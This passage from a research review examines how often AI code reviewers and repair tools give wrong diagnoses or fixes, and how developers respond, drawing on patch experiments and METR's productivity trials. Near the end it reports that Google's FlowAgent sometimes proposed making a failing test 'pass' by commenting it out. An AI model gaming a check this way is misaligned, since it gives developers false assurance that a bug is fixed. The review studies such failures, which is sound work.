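If bugs are uncommon, a 16% false rejection rate makes most alarms false. Suppose a team submits 100 programs and 10 have a bug. On average, the tool rejects 9.9 of the 10 buggy programs and 14.4 of the 90 correct ones (90 × 0.16). Of these 24.3 alarms, 59% are false. At the 14% rate for explanations without fixes, about 56% are false.

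These figures overstate the problem, because some of the programs the benchmark counted as correct had real bugs. Farrag checked the rejected programs against their requirements, looking for inputs that made them fail, and eventually confirmed defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when adding an explanation and a fix. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, since the search concentrated on programs a model had rejected. The share of rejections that are false alarms depends heavily on which rate is right and on how common bugs are.

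| Buggy programs per 100 | False alarms, original labels (16.0%) | False alarms, corrected labels (5.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 35% |
| 30 | 27% | 12% |

The corrections also show that a developer can be wrong to dismiss an alarm. Farrag's main check of rejected programs found 39 new defects, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had named the defect. The programs had passed their tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have called these alarms false.

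Tests can also mislead in the other direction. Of 121 fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the corrections, 86 passed the tests and 35 broke the program or did not run. A developer who applied one of the 86 might think the passing tests confirmed the bug, although the original program would have passed them too.

When a bug did exist, 99.5% of the models' explanations identified the right defect, as judged by other models, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. These results probably do not carry over to a large system, because a short, self-contained function has few places where a fault could be.

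Stronger models gave mixed results on false alarms. On the original labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs when it had to explain and fix, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. But Codex running GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 18.2% of the correct programs in a smaller set of 300, while accepting none of the buggy ones. It was allowed to run code and used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these, it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, which cannot show that the original was broken.

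### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these studies timed a person checking an AI's diagnosis, so they don't show how long an engineer would take to find out that an answer was wrong. Sol needed about 45 seconds per case in one of its faster set-ups, with 85.6% accuracy. The break-even accuracy calculated earlier was 73% if each accepted error causes an hour of rework and 92% if it causes four hours. An accuracy of 87% would exceed the first but not the second.

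The error rates also combine absurd answers with near misses. Tran and colleagues came closest to separating them by manually classifying wrong predictions. They attributed 84 to invented facts and 73 to faulty reasoning, and classified 103 as unknown errors. These categories do not separate invented facts that would be obvious to an engineer who knows the system from those that could take hours to disprove.

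No one measured how persuasive the wrong answers were, either. The researchers judged each diagnosis knowing the right answer. The vague answer about file uploads is easy to recognize as wrong when compared with a report that blames the load balancer, but an engineer would not have had that report during the outage.

Real incidents are probably harder to diagnose than the benchmark cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases, found 348 eligible, and chose 90 of those. They excluded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data, and they also excluded cases with several faults. These exclusions were reasonable for a fair comparison between tools, but they mean the 87% applies to single faults that left visible evidence. Engineers also have to diagnose failures with several causes or missing data, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

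## Experiments that gave developers wrong fixes or wrong causes

Several teams have deliberately given professional developers and students wrong diagnoses to measure how they respond. Most teams gave them code changes rather than written explanations, and took those changes from program repair tools that predate today's language models.

A program repair tool starts from a failing test, ranks the lines most likely to be at fault, makes many small changes to them, and reruns the tests after each change. A change that makes every test pass is called a *plausible patch*, even if it doesn't remove the fault. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, so many plausible patches are wrong. A wrong patch is much like a near miss, because it changes suspicious code and passes the check most developers would run first.

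### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 people from graduate software engineering classes for their 2022 experiment, which supplied the timings for the break-even calculation. Some were professional developers who had returned to study, and others had little experience outside university. Each had four hours to fix eight real bugs from open-source Java projects. Four people worked without help, and four received a list of the lines most likely to be at fault. The other twelve each received reports from one of three repair tools: PraPR, SimFix or ACS.

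Each report contained a log of the suspicious lines and the alterations the tool had tried, plus a plausible patch if the tool had found one. The researchers warned participants that the patches might be wrong and asked them to judge each patch before submitting their own fix. A submitted fix counted as correct if it passed the tests and did essentially the same thing as the project developers' fix.

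Participants recognised 21 of 23 correct patches as correct (91%) but only 5 of 21 wrong patches as wrong (24%). They believed most of the wrong patches even though they spent longer on them, an average of 10.3 minutes compared with 7.3 for the correct ones.

| What the report contained | Submitted fixes that were correct | Average time per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Only a log | 73% (11 of 15) | 21.3 minutes |
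| A wrong patch | 23% | 17.0 minutes |
| A correct patch | 88% | 19.8 minutes |

The paper gives no count for the 23%, and its count for correct patches, 28 of 31, comes to 90% and not 88%.

People who received a wrong patch finished 4.3 minutes sooner than people who had only a log, probably because most of them accepted the patch and stopped searching. As in the break-even calculation, the measured time doesn't include the later work of fixing the bug properly.

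Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Participants spent 17 minutes on each bug, including about ten judging the patch, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that they were not copying blindly. If so, most of them reached the wrong verdict after a real attempt to check, and telling developers to be more careful might not help much. The tests could not help them judge the patches either, because every patch had already passed.

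A wrong patch could also stop people from fixing a bug that others fixed. One numerical routine failed to reject certain invalid inputs. SimFix and ACS both produced wrong patches for it, and nobody with a report from either tool fixed the bug, though participants with only a list of likely locations did. People fixed two other bugs only when a tool had produced a correct patch. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The four people without help fixed 17 of their 32 bugs, the four with locations fixed 16, and the PraPR and SimFix groups fixed 15 each.

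The samples are small. A standard 95% interval around 5 out of 21 runs from about 11% to 45%, which is too narrow because at most 12 people made the 21 judgements and they saw the same few bugs. The experiment is good evidence that people find wrong patches much harder to recognise than correct ones, but it gives only rough estimates of the rates.

### Two more experiments with patches

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports a later experiment with more people and a cleaner design. The participants were 40 computer science students with a median of six years of programming experience. Each worked on four of nine real Java bugs, with about 30 minutes per bug. For one bug they received no suggestion, for one the developers' own fix, for one a correct patch from a repair tool, and for one a wrong patch that passed the tests. The students did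 not know which kind of patch they had. The repair tools were SimFix, TBar and Recoder. Recoder is a neural network trained on past bug fixes, but none of the three is a general-purpose language model.

| Result | No suggestion (40 tasks) | Wrong patch (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong fix that passes the tests | 6 | 27 |
| Fix that fails the tests | 4 | 2 |
| No fix submitted | 15 | 3 |

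Developers given a correct patch fixed the bug correctly in 93% of tasks. Tasks took an average of 24.9 minutes without a patch, 23.5 with a wrong one and 18.1 with a correct one. The small difference between the first two could easily be chance, so the wrong patches had no measurable effect on time.

The wrong patches led to 21 more wrong fixes that passed the tests. Correct fixes fell by only seven, while the number of people who submitted nothing fell by 12, which suggests that the patches mainly turned unsolved bugs into bugs that looked solved. This is arguably worse for a team than it sounds, because an unsolved bug stays on the list and somebody will look at it again. The statistical evidence is also much stronger for the rise in wrong fixes than for the fall in correct ones, which has about a 6% probability of arising by chance.

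Some participants doubted a patch but submitted it anyway. Participants rated the quality of wrong patches at 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches. One wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". In 30 of the 40 cases where participants received a wrong patch, they did not show that they understood the bug, and in 23 of those 30 they submitted the patch. A reviewer who asked them to explain the cause might therefore have caught many of the errors, although participants also did not show understanding in 30% of the cases where the suggestion was correct.

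The two teams seem to have disagreed about what counts as a wrong patch for one bug that both experiments used, in which a chart did not register to be notified of changes in its data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that SimFix could not fix this bug, while Eladawy and colleagues classed a SimFix patch for it as correct. At most four of the 21 judgements in the earlier experiment could have been about SimFix's patch for this bug. If all four are left out, participants still recognised the patch as wrong in at most 5 of the remaining 17 judgements, or 29%.

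*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), by Tao, Kim and colleagues, reports the oldest and largest of the three patch experiments. Tao and colleagues recruited 44 graduate students, 28 engineers from 11 companies and 23 workers from an online job marketplace. Participants received either the name of the faulty method (a named block of code) or one of two patches from the early repair tools GenProg and PAR. All the patches passed the tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked the patches by acceptability, and the researchers called the better-ranked patch for each bug "high-quality" and the other "low-quality".

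Across 337 submissions for five Java bugs, 48% of fixes were correct when people had only the buggy method's name, 71% when they also had a high-quality patch, and 33% when they had a low-quality one. The improvement with high-quality patches is statistically clear, but the decline with low-quality patches is not, since chance alone would produce a decline this large about 9% of the time. The quality labels reflect which patches readers liked, so the 33% does not purely measure the effect of wrong patches.

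High-quality patches helped most with the hardest bug, which had to be fixed five lines above the line that crashed. With the high-quality patch, 70% of submissions were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed the bug. For the easiest bug, people who had only the method's name did best. AI suggestions could therefore help a team most on the hard bugs where unaided developers are least able to recognise a wrong suggestion.

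Experience did little to protect developers from bad patches. People with more than the average 4.4 years of Java experience submitted correct fixes 60% of the time when given only the method's name, but 45% of the time when given a low-quality patch. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers were better at recognising wrong patches, though all their participants were students.

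Dividing the average time by the share of correct fixes gives the minutes of work per correct fix, a measure that combines speed and accuracy.

| Experiment | No patch | Wrong or low-quality patch | Correct or high-quality patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 29 | 74 | 22 |
| Eladawy and colleagues | 66 | 118 | 19 |
| Tao and colleagues | 36 | 49 | 21 |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because Eladawy and colleagues' figures include tasks that ended without a fix, and people without a patch had different amounts of other help across the experiments. Within each row, though, people spent about 1.4 to 2.5 times as long per correct fix with a wrong or low-quality patch as with no patch. The average time per bug was slightly lower with these patches in all three experiments, so the whole increase comes from wrong answers that people submitted.

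### One right answer among wrong ones

In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) tested letting developers choose among several suggested fixes. Twelve doctoral students at MIT worked on two bugs in C programs, one in a library for image files and the other in the programming language PHP. Six received only the faulty line. The other six received the line and five patches from Prophet, a repair tool that also predates language models. All five patches passed the tests, but only one was correct.

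People with patches submitted about as many correct fixes as people without them, and took about as long to submit their first. The six people with patches made 12 submissions. Seven of these were supplied patches, unchanged and usually wrong. Everyone who wrote their own fix had 40 minutes per bug. Those with 20 to 25 minutes made four submissions, all of them supplied patches or slight variations on them. Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to submit the tool's patches, but four submissions are weak evidence.

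Screen recordings show that people spent 21% of their time reading the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. Some searched the code for a variable that appeared only in a wrong patch's added condition, so the wrong patch created extra work. People also avoided patches that made large changes, and seem to have judged a patch partly by how small its change looked. The correct PHP patch effectively removed a whole condition, and people spent only about 3% of their time on patches of that kind.

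Alaboudi and LaToza also mixed right and wrong suggestions, but with a much better result. In the controlled experiment in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020), 20 graduate students, many of whom also worked as developers, debugged three short web programs. They had no help with one program, two possible fault locations for another, and two written hypotheses for the third. In each pair, the wrong suggestion came first and the right one second. The researchers took the hypotheses from Stack Overflow answers, so no AI was involved. For the wrong hypothesis, they looked for a question with similar symptoms but a different cause.

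With the two hypotheses, people fixed the bug in 16 of 20 sessions (80%), compared with 13 of 20 (65%) with locations and 11 of 20 (55%) without help. Alaboudi and LaToza describe this as making success six times more likely, but six is the ratio of the odds (successes divided by failures), not of the success rates. The odds were 16 to 4 with the hypotheses and 11 to 9 without help, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Adjusting for experience, knowledge and the difficulty of each program raises the ratio to 6.2. Debugging time did not change significantly.

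The experiment also recorded how often participants' own hypotheses were right in the sessions without help. When they had seen only the program's behaviour, 3 of their 27 hypotheses (11%) were right. This rose to 9 of 35 (26%) after they had read the code and 15 of 38 (39%) after they had run and edited it. AI hypotheses that are wrong half the time may therefore still be better than developers' own first guesses. But wrong AI hypotheses could affect the search for the bug differently, because people may drop their own wrong guesses more readily than a tool's, which nobody has tested.

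Of the 60 sessions, 20 ended in failure, and in six of those the participant had written down the right hypothesis about the cause before starting to edit the code. One person understood that a command returned a list of page elements, not a single element, but then tried to fix the bug by changing an unrelated name.

One wrong hypothesis did little harm here because participants could easily check it. The programs had between 36 and 45 lines, so a participant could read everything that mattered, and each hypothesis came with instructions for testing it. In one program, the wrong hypothesis blamed the property that makes a page element visible, and the instructions listed the valid settings, which anyone could compare with the code in a few seconds. In Cambronero and colleagues' experiment, where four wrong patches cancelled the benefit of a correct one, all five patches changed the same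 line and passed the same tests, so telling them apart required understanding a large, unfamiliar program.

Showing a rival explanation, which the developer in the connection-pool example lacked, probably helped as well. But the five patches also included a rival, and it made no difference there, so an alternative seems useful mainly when developers can easily compare the two. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people recognised every correct patch from the two tools that offered a single patch, but only 60% of the correct patches from PraPR, which offered five on average. PraPR's patches were also harder to read, so the number of patches may not be the only reason.

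Alaboudi and LaToza did not vary these features separately. Their result shows that giving developers a correct hypothesis and a wrong one together can be better than giving them none. But no participant received only a wrong hypothesis, so the study does not measure how much a single wrong diagnosis hinders developers, and a single wrong diagnosis is what an AI assistant usually gives when it errs.

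### Language models and loops of failed fixes

A wrong answer from a language model may lead to a long exchange, because people can question the model or paste an error message back and ask it to try again. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, recorded such exchanges in full. They randomly assigned volunteers with some programming experience to work with or without an AI model. Four people in the AI group did not show up, which left 10 with AI and 15 without. Each participant had up to two hours to fix nine small programs in Eiffel, a programming language that lets developers specify exactly what each piece of code must do.

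Participants could check every attempt with a *program prover*, which tries to show mathematically that the code meets its written specification for all inputs, not just the particular inputs a test would run. A plausible but wrong fix therefore fails the check, and the participant knows at once that something is still wrong.

Participants without AI typically solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. The AI seemed to speed up some of the easier tasks, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one. However, beginners solved more tasks with AI than without, and experts in Eiffel also seemed to benefit from it. The samples are too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers avoid detailed statistics.

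The recordings showed several participants in what the paper calls a "hallucination loop". The model suggested a wrong fix, the participant tried it, the prover rejected it, and the participant adjusted it or asked again without questioning the diagnosis behind it. This happened mainly on the two hardest tasks, for which the model never produced a correct fix. In a variant of the loop, the answer included the right change among several irrelevant ones. One participant tried such a list item by item and gave up before reaching the right change. Others made small, unsystematic edits to a rejected fix, hoping the prover would accept it.

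Experienced programmers sent an average of 4.9 prompts during the session, and inexperienced ones sent 25. The inexperienced programmers also used the model's output about ten times each, compared with about once for the experienced. Beginners were among the people the AI helped, so their extra prompts may not have been wasted. People sent an average of 3.6 prompts for a task they did not solve and 2.8 for one they did, so long loops of prompting were probably confined to a few people and the hardest tasks.

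When a prover is available, wrong advice mostly wastes developers' time. In the patch experiments, the wrong answer passed the tests and people finished early with a bad fix, whereas here it failed the prover's check and people kept working. Developers who can check a fix more strictly may therefore report *more* time lost to AI errors, even though fewer errors get through. However, few ordinary projects have a specification precise enough for a prover, so most developers are closer to the situation in the patch experiments.

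Fruitless loops still occur with newer models. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (November 2026), software engineering students described how they had used AI in their projects. One student who was stuck and short of time switched to a different model, but the models "kept giving similar answers". The study does not measure how often this happened or how much time it took.

The 2025 experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now far behind the best ones. Recent models find faults in small programs much more reliably. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) places them at the "accuracy ceiling" for this task. Optional tools for running and inspecting the code raised the accuracy of two models by only 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. Repeating the 2025 experiment with a recent model would probably produce fewer loops on programs of this size.

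*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, asked eight doctoral students to repair security flaws in short Python programs, half of the time with the same old model, GPT-4o mini. Participants could run functional tests, while hidden security tests checked whether the flaw was gone. They took 13.8 minutes on average with AI and 15.6 without. Two fixes passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and both came from people working without AI. The researchers expected the opposite, but 16 submissions in each condition are too few to conclude much. They plan a main study of 60 freelance developers, who will also be able to choose GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

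Eladawy and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how much a more accurate model would help. Suppose a tool suggests a patch for every bug, and people respond to right and wrong patches as they did in that experiment. Without a suggestion, 37.5% of tasks ended in a correct fix, compared with 20% after a wrong patch and 93% after a correct one. The tool then increases the number of correct fixes once more than about 24% of its patches are right:

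(37.5 − 20) / (93 − 20) ≈ 24%

The same calculation for wrong fixes that pass the tests gives a much higher threshold. These made up 15% of results without a suggestion, 67.5% after a wrong patch and 4.5% after a correct one:

(67.5 − 15) / (67.5 − 4.5) ≈ 83%

Developers using a tool whose accuracy is between 24% and 83% would therefore produce more correct fixes, but also more hidden errors, than they would without it. The best model in the tests of root cause analysis named the right component in 87% of cases, slightly above the 83% threshold, but naming a component is easier than writing a correct fix. People may also check less as they come to trust a tool, which would raise that threshold.

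### Why the results differ

In the experiments, people did much better with a right suggestion than with a wrong one, though the time they spent on the task did not reliably show the difference. The results conflict on whether wrong suggestions leave people worse off than no suggestion. How well people could check the suggestions explains much of this conflict. Wrong answers did the most damage when they passed the tests, and the least when a person could rule them out by reading a few lines of code. Tools can also improve checking. In *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020), even a set of entirely low-quality patches caused no significant loss when software helped developers eliminate them.

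The patch experiments probably understate how useful a wrong fix in the right place can be. Participants, including those in the comparison groups, usually knew roughly where the bug was from a list of lines, the name of a method or a failing test, so a suggestion that only pointed to the right area could add little. Developers facing a failure in a large system often lack that information, and even a wrong fix could help them find the right area.

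These experiments may also overstate the harm, because most participants were students working on programs they did not know. Someone who has maintained a program for years might recognise a wrong patch that looks reasonable to a newcomer. Tao and colleagues excluded people who knew the code to separate the effect of the patches from that of prior knowledge. Many reviewers of AI-written fixes do know the code, so the 24% recognition rate could be too low for them.

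The patch experiments also left out the written explanation that a language model gives with its fix. Research on automation bias (following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself) suggests that such an explanation could make a wrong patch more convincing. But it could also help developers notice that the patch is wrong, because it makes claims about the program that they can check. The web programmers in 2020 benefited from such claims, which came with instructions for testing them. If an assistant only asserts a cause, developers have to work out the test themselves.

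## Trials that timed programming work with and without AI

Researchers decided which answer each person received in the experiments with planted patches, but in ordinary work developers choose when to ask an AI tool, how long to persist with it and when to give up. A randomised trial can include these choices. Researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take.

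These trials measure total task time, which with AI includes writing prompts, waiting, reading the output, testing it, repairing it and sometimes starting again. A trial compares this total with the time for unaided work, but it doesn't separately measure the AI's accuracy (p) or the time needed to check right answers (Vc) and wrong ones (Vw). A tool that is usually right but slow to check could produce the same total as one that is often wrong but quick to reject. Researchers have to record what people did during the task to distinguish these cases.

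Early trials mostly found that AI saved a lot of time. In the best known, GitHub's researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server, and those with the company's Copilot assistant finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, found that this was the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covered. The developers in GitHub's trial could see the automatic tests their program had to pass, so they probably spent little time on checking. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at three companies, that measured productivity by finished pieces of work rather than hours. Productivity rose by 26% on average but hardly at all for senior developers who knew their code.

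### METR's 2025 trial

The trial with the most detail on checking used tools that are now old. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, including bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

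The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and a plain ratio of average times gives a 34% slowdown. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted the model

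log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's earlier forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. The slowdown is e^β − 1. Several other ways of estimating it gave similar results. One that allowed for the small number of developers gave a somewhat wider interval, and since the original interval starts at only 2%, the evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is decent but not overwhelming.

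### Whether checking explains the slowdown

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. This acceptance rate measures something different from the 42% break-even accuracy calculated from Zhang and colleagues' timings, because a task can involve many generated changes, and an accepted change may still be wrong or need work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the AI's code. All said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

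Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings to find out how developers spent their time. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) correctly describes the 9% as time spent cleaning AI code, but *Agentic Much?* (2026) wrongly describes it as time spent waiting. The mistake matters because a faster model would reduce waiting, but somebody would still have to read the output.

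A 9% share cannot explain a 19% slowdown by itself. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, and 9% of 119 is about 11 minutes. Removing those would leave about 108 minutes, and removing the waiting too would leave between 103 and 104, which is still longer than the task takes without AI.

This calculation probably understates checking. The labels had a separate category for testing and debugging, so time spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked may fall under that category rather than in the 9%. Abandoned attempts are also hard to count. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted every change and did the work without it. That hour must have included prompting, waiting and testing as well as reading, and nearly all of it belongs to Vw.

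Such losses can raise the average time even if they are rare. If tasks take two hours, losing an hour on one in ten would add 5% to the average. But rare losses can't fully explain the slowdown, because tasks done with AI took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, among short tasks as well as long ones.

The slowdown had other likely causes. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence that five contributed: the AI's low reliability, developers' excessive optimism about it, their deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, and unwritten information that the AI lacked. For example, one developer knew that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with old data, but the model didn't have that information. Expertise reduces the time developers need without AI, and missing context reduces the share of right answers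 from the AI. Both make it harder for a tool to save time, however long a check takes. The evidence for each factor is weak, however, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

Inexperience with the tools seems a less likely cause, but the evidence on it is shaky. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience at first appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

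The 19% figure also excludes the time colleagues spent reviewing the developers' work. It does include the time developers spent on revisions after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a reviewer took half an hour to catch a wrong diagnosis, only the time spent on the resulting revisions would count.

### Why developers misjudged their own speed

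Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. Anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it, so a lasting slowdown depends on developers not noticing the effect.

The developers recorded their time fairly accurately. When Becker and colleagues replaced the developers' own time records with the lengths of their screen recordings, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' records for the same tasks. The developers misjudged how their time compared with what the same task would have taken without AI. Somebody who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI has no way to observe that it would have taken 75 without it.

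Developers may have judged how long tasks took by how much effort they required. Several found work with AI easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, which suggests that they valued something besides speed. Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, a web-browser engine written in JavaScript, wrote on domenic.me that repetitive tasks became a kind of game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible. Denicola found this more fun than writing similar code over and over, but didn't think it was faster. The wasted time became obvious only when Denicola reread the notes written after each task.

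One of those tasks was almost entirely diagnosis, finding out why a single test sometimes took more than 70 seconds. Denicola had estimated 30 minutes, and with AI it took 4 hours and 7 minutes. Denicola points out that it might have taken even longer without AI. Estimates for other tasks were also wrong, some too low and some too high. For example, a bug fix without AI took 6 minutes instead of the expected 20. Individual tasks like these cannot show how much time AI added or saved, which is why the trial needed random assignment.

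The developers did, however, have some idea of which tasks suited AI, even though they were wrong about the size of its effect. They were not slowed down on the third of tasks where they expected AI to help most, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help. A developer's sense that AI helps more with one kind of bug than another may therefore be useful, even if their estimate of the hours saved is unreliable.

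The difference between felt and measured speed also appears outside METR's trial. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a November review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found no single stable answer to whether these tools make developers more productive, and found that results based on perception were more positive than objective measurements. Surveys that ask developers how much time they lose to wrong AI diagnoses probably have the same weakness. They may well underestimate the lost time, because work with AI can feel easier than it is.

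### METR's second trial

METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
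| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign in this table means that tasks took less time with AI. In the new results, METR estimates that the returning developers were faster with AI. Some accounts have understandably read these results as a slowdown, because METR's post calls them "a speedup of -18%". Denicola uses the opposite convention from this table, treating a slowdown as a negative speedup, and so writes the interval for the first trial's slowdown as −40% to −2%.

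Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out no effect. METR thinks the true savings are larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

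METR relies partly on developers' beliefs about where AI helps, which its first trial had shown to be badly wrong. But its argument holds if developers correctly rank tasks by how much AI helps, even if they misjudge the amounts. If they can tell which tasks suit AI, as they partly could in 2025, a trial without those tasks will underestimate the savings. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

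Developers presumably expect AI to do well on tasks where its answers are usually right and easy to verify. Holding those tasks back from a trial would make checking seem to take longer than it does in daily work. The missing developers could bias the result in the same direction, if people who rely heavily on AI have learned to check it faster or check it less.

### Tools and trials since then

AI agents have improved greatly since both trials. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The 19% slowdown was measured with older tools, so it is not an estimate for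 current ones.

A longer time horizon means more right answers on long tasks, but it doesn't measure how long a person needs to recognise the wrong ones. Half the attempts fail on tasks as long as the horizon. Failures are easy to identify on tasks with an automatic score, but a developer with a 27-hour piece of work and no such score would have to find out whether it was right. Progress has also been less even on work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they were given useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier. Debugging is only partly easy to score, because a machine can check whether a test passes but often can't check whether the explanation is right.

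Newer trials with coding agents have not filled this gap. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but knew less about their own code afterwards. The students were writing new code rather than fixing bugs, and all of them had AI, so the speed result shows only that the agent was faster than a deliberately limited chatbot.

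There is less evidence on debugging alone. *Time Travel* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to search a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. Seven developers who did not know the code each handled one bug by hand and another with the tool, and reported spending 45.6% less time with the tool. The true figure could be very different, because the sample was small, the bugs differed between the two conditions, and the saving was self-reported. The developers' unfamiliarity with the code also favours the tool, if METR's finding about expertise is right.

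Google has far more data, but it includes no timings to compare. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes FlowAgent, an agent that proposes fixes when a developer's change fails its tests. Three expert developers judged its fixes accurate for 67% of the failures they evaluated. In daily use from October 2025, it suggested 295,508 fixes, and developers accepted 28,554 of them, just under 10%. Some of the rest probably went unread, so they weren't all necessarily wrong. Google's engineers want the agent to be faster because developers may move on before a suggestion arrives.

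Still, developers left about nine suggestions unused for each one they accepted. An accepted fix would have to save almost five minutes to make up for the unused suggestions if developers spent an average of 30 seconds on each, or about 47 minutes if they spent five minutes on each. Users told interviewers that the agent saved them time, which suggests that most bad suggestions were quick to dismiss. Some certainly were, such as those that made a failing test "pass" by commenting it out. However, interviews are weak evidence about time, as METR's first trial showed.

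### Several agents at once

Many developers now give tasks to several agents and move between them. Denicola came to prefer this approach, because an agent stuck for half an hour matters little if the developer is reviewing another agent's work. METR's first trial was not designed to measure this way of working. In the second trial, some developers found it hard to report the time they spent on a task, because they did unrelated work while the agent was running.

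Suppose a developer runs three agents for an hour and finishes three bugs, each of which would have taken 40 minutes by hand. Each bug was open for 60 minutes, so by elapsed time it took 50% longer with AI. If the hour is divided equally among the bugs, each took 20 minutes, half the time it would have taken by hand. The second figure better reflects the developer's output, but neither measures how long the checking took. The developer may have spent 40 minutes on one misleading diagnosis and ten on each of the others. The developer also has to recall the details of each bug when switching to it, and it is unclear whether that counts as checking.

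Deng (2026), in METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, used records of real work instead of running a trial. The records covered 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful results without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time people spent gave time savings factors between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

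Deng treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain. People use AI for work they would not otherwise do. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about its own estimates of time saved by engineers working on OpenAI's Codex. The model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI were usually higher than people's own. When several staff estimated their daily savings, every estimate was below the calculated one. If they were as optimistic as the developers in 2025, the true savings were even lower.

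The method is also poor at detecting time spent checking. Deng counted ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to an agent. A developer who asks a question at 10:02, studies the logs to test the answer and replies at 10:35 has worked for 33 minutes, but the method counts only two windows, or 20 minutes. It is most likely to miss the long, silent checks that a plausible but wrong explanation requires.

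Wrong answers that people accept distort the result further, because the model counted a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint. An engineer who believed a wrong diagnosis and started on the next task would raise the savings factor. Rejecting the same diagnosis after a long check would lower it, because the time counted but the rejected work was worth nothing.

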